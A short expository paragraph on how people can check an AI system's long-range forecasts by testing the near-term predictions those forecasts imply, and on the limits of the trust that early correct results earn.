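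When a question takes decades to answer, people can leave less room for AI reasoning to differ from human reasoning by testing the parts that can be checked sooner. A forecast of a policy's effects in fifty years, for example, may imply something about next year's prices or employment. A system that predicts those correctly deserves more trust about the mechanisms it used to predict them. Its judgement about effects that depend on other mechanisms still rests on assumptions that the early results have not tested.
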